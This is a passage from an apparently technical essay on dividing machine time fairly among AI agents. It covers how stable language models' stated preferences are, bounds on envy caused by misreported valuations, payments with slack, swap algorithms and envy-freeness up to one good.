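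If the valuation is superadditive, adding up the scores of single machines gives only a lower limit on a bundle's value, so the organiser has to test bundles. Testing every possible bundle from twenty machines would take far too long, but the organiser can use the classical proxy's method. It starts with all twenty, removes one at a time, and puts a machine back if the score falls. After twenty further trials, the organiser has a smaller bundle that performs just as well, provided that extra machines never lower the score. The agent may have other uses for the machines it removed, and finding those uses takes more trials.

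Performance can't measure value when the result comes too late or has no score. A trial can show how fast Viktor's experiments run and how many of Nadia's tests finish overnight. It can't show whether the experiments' findings will improve Viktor's paper or how much an executive will care about Nadia's results on Monday. The measured value also applies only to the job and agent tested. A better model might get more out of the same machine, so the organiser would have to repeat the trials after an upgrade.

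Developers can also train an objective into a model, but then nobody can read it directly. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained an open model further on choices between investment portfolios. They set several target levels of risk aversion in advance, and the model's later choices matched them closely. This suggests that developers can install a fairly precise preference, at least for one narrow kind of choice. They would still have to observe the model's choices to check that the preference holds for other kinds.

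### Asking models about their own preferences

Models' own preferences are more consistent than their reputation suggests, but mostly in how they rank options. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between portfolios described by an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of risk. After correcting for the order of the options, they found that every model consistently preferred a higher return with lower risk. Cycles, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, were rare. On a scale where 1 means no cycles, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.86 and the other eleven models scored at least 0.96.

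The strength of the preferences was much less stable. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the others should not affect the odds of choosing between the original two. On a scale where 1 means no change in those odds, the models scored from 0.12 to 0.92. Most models also favoured one position when the two options were identical, which is harmless in itself because both choices give the same result. So a model could rank bundles sensibly while the gaps in value between them still depend on which other bundles are listed. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so agents that do reason first may be more consistent.

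Order effects can also look like noise. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the smaller sum could meet the deadline. Qwen3 4B still chose the larger sum about half of the time. Its choices mainly followed the position of the options, though the even split looked like guessing. Repeating the question in the same order would have made a wrong answer look reliable.

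Frontier models did far better, with the larger Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 making coherent choices in 95% to 100% of cases. Some smaller Claude models matched them by using a simple rule that failed at longer horizons, so a good score doesn't always mean that a model has weighed the options. How consistent a model seems also depends on the question. Even Qwen3 4B kept a stable preference when the options changed places in questions without a deadline.

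Other experiments compare what models endorse in general, called stated preferences, with what they choose in concrete cases, called revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) used 23 general questions, each with several concrete scenarios. The probability that a model followed a given principle differed between the general questions and the scenarios by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

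Part of this gap may be due to differences between the questions. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one scenario, a car could avoid five pedestrians only by hitting two other people. Someone with settled views could reasonably answer these differently. A fairer test of a valuation would be to describe the same bundle in different words.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the gap between models' stated values and their choices comes from forcing them to choose. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract comparisons, they did so in 48% to 100% of cases. Their remaining answers predicted their forced choices in the dilemmas much better than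 forced abstract answers did. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the abstract and dilemma rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This correlation also tended to be higher for more capable models, so many models seem to have some settled priorities.

When the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made few definite choices. "Depends" can be a sensible answer to an abstract question, but it is harder to justify when a model gives it in nearly every concrete case, as some did. Forcing such a model to choose makes it appear to have a preference, and demanding a dollar value would presumably do the same.

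Inconsistent choices might also come from several preferences within one model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models by having them compare every pair among 50 items, in four wordings and both orders. It repeated this for jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. If a model with one ranking plus random noise chooses X over Y and Y over Z, each at least half of the time, it should choose X over Z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule by more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

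Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The estimated number of rankings ranged from one to almost five. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the moral dilemmas and both factual tasks, but about three for jokes. Several rankings can reflect confusion about facts rather than several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver third by population in some of its rankings and 41st in another. The method also can't fully rule out errors that affect related comparisons in the same way.

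If a model switches between rankings, its average valuations can misrepresent all of them. Suppose a model values machine *a* at 10 and *b* at 2 in half of its runs, and the reverse in the other half. The average is 6 for each machine, which suggests that the model is indifferent, though it prefers one machine in every run. Repeated questions would reveal the two groups of answers, but an organiser would still have to decide which group should count.

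None of these five studies had models value bundles with complements. Consistent answers about single items would not show that values for bundles can be elicited reliably, because agent 1's value of 12 for the pair cannot be derived from its values of 2 for each machine. Researchers could test this directly by asking a model to price each machine and the pair, varying the wording and the listed alternatives, and allowing it to say that it has no preference.

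### What money is worth to a model

Quasilinear utility also requires a constant exchange rate between bundles and money. For an agent with a principal, the rate is the principal's, and the proxy has to learn it. Huang and colleagues gave their simulated bidders dollar values from the start. Soumalias and colleagues didn't need dollar values, because students don't pay for courses with money.

If the preferences are the model's own, it isn't clear that money has a stable value to it. The size of the reward had almost no effect on Qwen3 4B's choices in the deadline experiment, even though the later sum ranged from $100,000 to $500,000. Stronger models respond to amounts more sensibly, but their exchange rate may still vary.

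Attitudes to risk provide indirect evidence. An agent with quasilinear utility cares only about the average amount of money it can expect, so it should ignore risk. Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio with expected return *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, both in percent, at

*V* = *μ* − *β*(*μ*² + *σ*²),

where *β* measures risk aversion and would be zero for such an agent. They found a positive *β* for all twelve models, from about 0.003 to 0.011.

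Under this formula, each extra unit of money adds less value than the last. When a return is certain, an extra percentage point is worth 1 − 2*βμ*. As the return rises from 2% to 18%, the value of an extra point falls by about 10% for Qwen3 8B, the least risk-averse model, and by about 38% for Ministral 3 8B, the most risk-averse. These percentages depend on the assumed formula. If they are roughly right, a constant exchange rate may be a fair approximation for small payments but not for large ones.

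The value an agent places on a payment also depends on when it arrives. A common formula for impatience puts today's value of a sum *r* that arrives after *t* days at *r*/(1 + *kt*). Rios-Sialer and colleagues report a *k* of about 0.013 for people and below 0.005 for the language models they tested. $100 promised in 30 days is therefore worth about $72 now at the human rate and at least $87 at the models' rates. Reasoning before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. A payment at the end of the month could therefore be worth different amounts to two models, or to one model with different instructions.

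It is still uncertain whether such choices reflect what money is worth to the model. The sums were hypothetical, and the portfolio question resembles a request for financial advice, so a model may choose cautiously because its training data contain advice to human investors to be cautious. A more convincing experiment would give a model credits that it could save or spend on things it tends to choose, and test whether each extra credit changes its choices by the same amount. Developers could instead train a constant exchange rate into a model, much as Buchanan and Foster trained in a level of risk aversion, but the organiser would then be eliciting a valuation that the developer chose.

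## What do wrong valuations do to the result, and what limits the damage?

Small errors in the reported valuations leave only a little envy. A large error can send items to the wrong agents, and payments may then be unable to remove the envy until the organiser reallocates the items. The organiser can limit the damage by setting payments that leave room for error, or by asking agents to choose between options instead of reporting numbers. Neither method helps when an agent has no settled preference.

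### Small errors

Let *r<sub>i</sub>* be agent *i*'s reported valuation and *v<sub>i</sub>* its true one, and suppose the two never differ by more than *e* for any bundle. If the payments remove all envy according to the reports, then

*v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) + *t<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *r<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>i</sub>*) + *t<sub>i</sub>* − *e* ≥ *r<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*) + *t<sub>j</sub>* − *e* ≥ *v<sub>i</sub>*(*A<sub>j</sub>*) + *t<sub>j</sub>* − 2*e*,

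so agent *i* truly envies agent *j* by at most 2*e*. The worst case arises when an agent overstates its own bundle by *e* and understates the other's by *e*. If it overstates both equally, the errors cancel. An agent that holds nothing can't misjudge its own bundle, so its envy is at most *e*.

The group may also miss the best allocation. The reports can overstate the chosen allocation's total value by up to *ne* and understate the best allocation's total value by up to the same amount, so the welfare loss is at most 2*ne*.

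These bounds concern whole bundles. An organiser who estimates the value of each item and adds up the estimates can end up with much larger errors. Dang, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences*, study this for additive valuations without payments. Agents take turns, and each gets the remaining item with the highest estimated value to it. If every estimate is within ε of the truth and no item is worth more than *b*, true envy is at most

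2ε⌈*m*/*n*⌉ + *b*,

where ⌈*m*/*n*⌉ is the number of items per agent, rounded up. With 60 machine-hours, three agents and errors of up to 0.1 per hour, that is 4 plus the value of one hour.

No deterministic method can guarantee envy below 2ε*m*/*n*. Suppose every estimate is one half. In any allocation, the agent with the second-largest bundle may actually value each of its own items at ½ − ε and each item in the largest bundle at ½ + ε. Its envy is then at least 2ε times the average number of items per agent, *m*/*n*.

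That worst case occurs only if all the errors point the same way, as they might when an agent consistently misreads its principal. If the agent's value for each of 100 items is off by about 0.1, its total for the bundle is typically off by about 1 when the errors are independent, but by about 10 when it overestimates every item.

Errors matter less when there are many items and agents have different tastes. Dang and colleagues show that if all true values are drawn independently from one distribution, giving each item to the agent with the highest noisy estimate very probably leaves nobody envious. A second result covers agents with similar tastes, provided the errors are small and no agent's valuation is a multiple of another's. Two copies of a model with the same preferences would violate the last condition.

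When items are complements, a small factual mistake can cause a large error in the reported value. If a job needs twenty machines and its agent believes that nineteen are enough, the agent may report a value of 100 for a bundle of nineteen machines that is worth nothing.

### An error that payments cannot repair

Suppose that agent 1 in the running example reports a value of 12 for the two machines together, though their true value to it is only 6, and gets both because of this report. Agent 2 values the pair at 7, so it envies agent 1 unless it is paid at least 7 more than agent 1. But agent 1 envies agent 2 if the difference is more than 6, so no payments can make this allocation envy-free.

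How much envy remains depends on the payments. With the smallest subsidies (0, 7 and 7), agent 1 has a utility of 6 and envies the others by 1. With Knaster payments, agent 1 pays 8 for machines it values at 6 while the others receive 4 each, so it envies them by 6. The best compromise is to pay agents 2 and 3 each 6.5 more than agent 1. Agents 1 and 2 then envy each other by 0.5.

Payments can keep all envy to at most λ exactly when no cycle in the envy graph has an average weight per arrow above λ. This follows from subtracting λ from every arrow's weight and applying the earlier theorem about cycles. Here, the arrows between agents 1 and 2 weigh −6 and 7, which average 0.5, so even the best compromise leaves some agent with envy of at least 0.5.

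The consequences of reporting 12 depend on the true value:

| Agent 1's true value for the pair | Can new payments remove the envy? | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | Yes | None |
| From 7 to 9 | Yes | Up to 2 |
| Below 7 | No | More than 2 |

At a true value of 6, the group loses 3, because agents 2 and 3 could have produced 9 with one machine each.

The opposite error is harder to notice. If agent 1 reports 6 for a pair worth 12 to it, the machines go to agents 2 and 3, and welfare falls by 3. Payments can still remove all the envy, so no agent has a complaint that would reveal the mistake.

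An organiser can correct payments after finding an error but can't reassign machine time that an agent has already used, so it is worth checking for errors before the jobs run.

### How much the organiser has to know

The organiser can test an allocation and set the payments using only the *n*-by-*n* table of agents' values for the current bundles. Once the payments are set, it can check for envy without any numbers by asking each agent whether it would rather have any other agent's package. If agent 1's true value is 6, it would answer yes under the smallest subsidies and under Knaster payments, which would expose the error.

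Payments also make it easier to find an envy-free outcome. *Communication Complexity of Discrete Fair Division* (Plaut and Roughgarden, 2017) studies how much information agents must exchange to find an envy-free allocation without payments, or to establish that none exists. With three or more agents, the amount can grow exponentially with the number of items, even if valuations are submodular. The same is true if each agent only has to value its own bundle at no less than some small fixed fraction of its value for any other. With payments, matching any *n* bundles to the *n* agents takes only *n*² values, one for each agent and bundle.

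Finding the best allocation is much harder. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any procedure guaranteed to find a maximum-welfare allocation must also discover prices that support it. With two agents, this can mean a price for every non-empty bundle, which is as many numbers as one agent's complete valuation. For 30 items, that is over a billion. The result holds even if all agents are honest.

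Nisan and Segal described a billion numbers as too many for any human or machine to communicate. A computer can now send that many easily, but somebody still has to work them out. That may take little computation if the agent has a formula, but it is infeasible if each value requires a trial run or a question to a principal.

Complements make the search harder because a bundle can be valuable even when its parts are worth nothing on their own. With additive valuations, an organiser can look for a valuable item by splitting the items into two groups, asking for the value of each and continuing with the better one. Each step keeps at least half of the value. But if an agent's job needs two particular machines that land in different groups, both groups are worth nothing to the agent, so the answers don't show where to look. A job that needs ten particular machines out of twenty could need any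 of 184,756 combinations.

According to *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), a manageable amount of communication can guarantee half of the maximum welfare if valuations are subadditive. For general valuations and a fixed number of agents *k*, giving everything to the agent who values it most guarantees 1/*k* of the maximum, and guaranteeing more takes an exponential amount of communication. Plaut and Roughgarden find a similar pattern for two agents without payments. If valuations are submodular, a manageable amount of communication, without randomness, is enough to find an allocation in which each agent values its own bundle at least 99% as much as the other's, or to establish that none exists. For subadditive valuations, this is possible only for percentages up to 50%, and for unrestricted valuations, it isn't possible for any positive percentage.

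Restrictions on valuations can reduce how much agents must report. If the machines are identical, an agent's valuation depends only on how many it gets. Nisan and Segal show that finding the exact optimum can then take as many numbers as there are machines, but getting arbitrarily close takes far less communication. If the machines differ but only pairs have extra value together, an agent can report a value for each machine and a bonus for each pair, in the format that Abraham and colleagues propose. For twenty machines, that is 210 numbers instead of more than a million. But this format can't express the value of a job that needs three machines at once, so it would introduce an error for such jobs.

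### Payments with slack

The organiser usually has some choice over payments, and can use it to allow for errors. If agent 1 has both machines and all the reports are correct, agents 2 and 3 must each receive between 7 and 12 more than agent 1. The payment rules described so far choose different points in this range:

| Payments | Gap between the others' payment and agent 1's | How far agent 1 can have overstated the pair | How far agent 2 can have understated it |
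|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest subsidies | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| VCG | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Midpoint | 9.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Knaster | 12 | 0 | 5 |

The smallest subsidies and Knaster payments are at opposite ends of the range of envy-free gaps, where even a tiny error by one agent can create envy. With a gap of 9.5, either agent's valuation, or both, can be off by 2.5 without creating envy. If the transfers balance, agent 1 pays about 6.33 and the others receive about 3.17 each. If a sponsor funds the transfers, its total payment rises from 14 to 19.

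The midpoint is a sensible choice when all reports are equally doubtful. If the organiser has measured agent 1's value in trial runs but agent 2's value of 7 is only self-reported, the organiser should choose a larger gap to leave more room for error in agent 2's report.

*Robust Rent Division* (Peters, Procaccia and Zhu, 2022) develops this idea for flatmates who take one room each. It defines slack as the smallest amount by which any flatmate prefers their own room to another, given the rents. If the slack is *s*, nobody becomes envious as long as each flatmate's errors add up to at most *s* over all the rooms, or if no single value is off by more than *s*/2. The proof treats each room as a single object, so it also applies to fixed bundles of machines.

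In their example, three flatmates share a rent of $1,000:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's value | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Bob's value | 300 | 700 | 0 |
| Charlie's value | 300 | 100 | 600 |
| Rent under Spliddit's rule | 100 | 500 | 400 |
| Rent with the most slack | 200 | 450 | 350 |

Alice gets room 1, Bob room 2 and Charlie room 3. Spliddit's rule maximises the lowest utility, which here gives each flatmate 200. But Bob would also get 200 from room 1, so he becomes envious if he finds a defect in his own room and lowers its value to 600. With the other rents, everyone prefers their own room by at least 150, and Bob remains satisfied. However, Alice's utility falls to 100, while Bob's and Charlie's rise to 250 each. *Robust Rental Harmony*, an earlier online tool, also chooses prices as far from envy as possible, because people's preferences change over time.

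There is no slack between two agents with identical valuations, because they must value their two packages equally or one would envy the other. Identical valuations may be common among copies of one model if the models' own preferences count. Peters and colleagues make the smallest slack as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on, so that identical agents don't prevent the others from having slack. In the running example, agents 2 and 3 both hold nothing and must receive equal payments, but the rule still gives the gap of 9.5.

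Peters and colleagues also tried two sampling methods. Both add random noise to the reports many times; one then chooses the rents that most often avoid envy, and the other chooses those that lead to the least envy on average. In tests on 1,000 real problems from Spliddit, with values randomly raised or lowered by a few per cent, both methods and the slack rule clearly beat Spliddit's own method. The sampling methods did worse when the noise came from a different distribution than the one they assumed, while the slack rule still did well. The slack rule therefore seems the better choice for AI agents, because nobody can yet describe their errors precisely.

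Slack also determines how many times a question is worth repeating. If agent 1's replies scatter around its true value with a standard deviation of 5, the average of 16 replies has a standard error of 1.25. A slack of 2.5 is twice that, so agent 1 has about a 2% chance of overstating the pair by too much. With half the slack, the same confidence takes four times as many replies. Li, Ling and colleagues found the same relationship for two agents with additive valuations and no payments in *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods via Noisy Queries* (2026). If some allocation leaves each agent preferring its own bundle by at least Δ, and Δ isn't too small, finding an envy-free allocation of *m* goods takes roughly *m*<sup>2.5</sup>/Δ² noisy questions.

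Both calculations assume that errors are independent and centred on a fixed true value. Li and colleagues warn that earlier replies may influence later ones. With an AI agent, the organiser can avoid this by starting a new conversation each time, though errors caused by the wording would remain.

Slack does not protect against lying. If the organiser always picks the midpoint, agent 1 can report 9.1 instead of 12, which lowers the gap to 8.05 and its own payment from 6.33 to about 5.37.

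### Asking for choices instead of numbers

An agent may know which of two bundles it prefers without being able to put a value on either. Dang and colleagues therefore estimate values from repeated comparisons of two items. They assume that an agent usually picks the better item, and does so more often when the difference in value is greater. If it picks *a* over *b* in 90% of trials and *c* over *d* in 55%, then *a* and *b* must differ more in value than *c* and *d*. Quadrupling the number of repetitions halves the estimation error.

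Comparisons like these show how much items differ in value but not how much an average item is worth. An error in that average matters only when bundles differ in size, as they do whenever one agent gets both machines, because it affects bundles of the same size equally. Taking turns keeps bundle sizes within one item of each other.

The method also depends on agents making mistakes, because a capable model that picks the better item every time reveals only how it ranks the items, not how much more it values one than another. And comparisons that don't involve money can't be used to set payments.

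Asking agents to compare bundles with cash solves both problems. In the running example, the organiser could ask each agent whether it would rather have both machines or 9.5 in cash. Agent 1 chooses the machines, and the other two choose the cash. Those three answers show that a gap of 9.5 is envy-free, and no agent has to name a number. Slack makes the answers more reliable because it keeps the two options well apart in value.

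If agent 1's true value is 6, all three agents choose the cash, so the organiser discovers the problem before handing out any machines. It could then offer single machines too, at prices of 4 for *a*, 3 for *b* and 7 for the pair. Agent 2 would choose *a*, agent 3 would choose *b* and agent 1 would choose nothing, for a welfare of 9. The outcome would be envy-free because every agent would get its favourite package from the same price list. If the organiser misjudges the agents' values, some machines may stay unsold or two agents may want the same one, but it learns this from their choices.

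Nisan and Segal's theorem limits this approach, because finding prices that lead to the best allocation can require exponentially many of them. Agents also choose honestly only if they can't influence the prices. If agent 1 really values the pair at 12 but expects the organiser to lower a price that nobody accepts, it may choose the cash at first and wait for a lower price.

Aziz's swap algorithm lets the agents find payments among themselves. It adapts an auction method that Dimitri Bertsekas published in 1988, and works for any valuations. Agents start with any allocation and no payments, and choose a tolerance ε. They then repeat three steps:

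1. An agent that prefers another's package by more than ε picks its favourite package, and the two agents swap bundles.
2. The agent that gave up its bundle takes over the other's old payment along with the other's old bundle.
3. The agent that wanted the swap pays the old price of its new bundle, plus the amount by which it preferred that package to its second choice, plus ε.

The algorithm uses only the agents' values for the current bundles, and it stops when no agent is envious by more than ε. The total value is then within *n*ε of the best that reassigning those bundles could achieve, though a smaller ε can mean proportionally more swaps.

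Suppose agent 1 starts with both machines, which are really worth 6 to it, and ε is 0.1. Agent 2 values agent 1's package at 7 more than its own, so it takes the machines and pays 7.1. Agents 1 and 3 value the machines at only 6, so they don't want them at that price. Agent 2 would be better off with nothing, but only by 0.1, so the algorithm stops. With balanced transfers, agent 2 pays about 4.73 and the others receive about 2.37 each.

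The algorithm fixed an allocation that payments alone could not fix, because it moved the machines. But it moves only whole bundles, so it reaches a welfare of 7, while splitting the pair would give 9. It also relies on agents to state their preferences honestly. If agent 2 knew that the machines were worth only 6 to the others, it could offer 6.1 instead of 7.1 and still keep them.

### Accepting envy over one item

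Settling for envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), the weaker standard mentioned earlier, also reduces the information needed. EF1 permits envy that would end if one item were removed from the envied bundle. A simple method achieves it for all monotone valuations, including those with complements. The method hands out the items one by one, always to an agent whom nobody envies. If every agent is envied, some of them form a cycle in which each prefers the next one's bundle. Each agent in the cycle then takes the bundle it prefers, and this repeats until there is an agent whom nobody envies.

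This takes on the order of *mn* values, or about 60 for three agents and twenty machines. The values are used only to determine which bundle an agent prefers, so reporting 12 instead of 6 does no harm unless it changes the agent's ranking of two bundles.

Methods in two papers from November 2026 need even fewer questions when there are many items and valuations are additive. *Computing EF1 Allocations with Few Value Queries* (Dupré la Tour and Igarashi, 2026) gives a method that uses on the order of *n*<sup>5</sup>(log *m*)² values. *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives one that uses on the order of *n*<sup>8</sup> log *m* comparisons and no numerical values. For a fixed number of agents, no method can improve on the logarithm in the second formula.

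These savings matter only for very large problems. An additive valuation consists of *m* numbers, so an organiser can learn three agents' full valuations from 3*m* values. Ignoring constant factors, Dupré la Tour and Igarashi's formula gives a smaller number only when there are more than about 16,000 items. Dividing up a year of machine-hours might involve that many items, but dividing up a cluster with a few large machines would not.

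EF1 also works poorly with complements, as the earlier example of three machines showed. In the running example, it rules out giving both machines to agent 1, because agent 2 would still envy agent 1 if either machine were removed. The simple method might give *a* to agent 1 and *b* to agent 2, for a welfare of only 3. The organiser could then raise welfare to 9 and remove all the envy by matching these bundles to the agents who value them most and adding payments, but this again requires numerical values.

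### Matching the remedy to the error

The previous section distinguished noise, dependence on wording, strategic misreporting and the absence of a settled preference. The remedies cover the first three unevenly:

| Remedy | Noise | Dependence on wording | Strategic misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments with slack | Yes, up to the slack | Yes, up to the slack | No |
| Repeated comparisons | Yes | Only if wording and order vary | No |
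| Swap algorithm | Only if small compared with ε | No | No |
| Package prices | Yes, unless value and price are close | Yes, unless value and price are close | Yes, if agents can't influence the prices |
| EF1 | Yes, unless bundles are close in value | Yes, unless bundles are close in value | No |

A cautious organiser could combine several of these measures by setting package prices before hearing from the agents, leaving wide margins where it can, and asking each agent in several wordings whether it would prefer another agent's package. This would probably catch most errors in simple cases like the running example.

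It would not catch an agent that misunderstands its principal in the same way every time, because such an agent gives consistent answers, chooses confidently from the price list and reports no envy. Only the principal or a trial run of the job can reveal the mistake.

No remedy works if the agent has no settled preference. Suppose two copies of the earlier model, which sometimes values *a* at 10 and *b* at 2 and sometimes the reverse, get one machine each. Each copy sometimes prefers the other's machine by 8, so to be satisfied in every run it must receive at least 8 more than the other copy, which no payments can achieve for both. Better questions would not help, because every answer was accurate when the model gave it.
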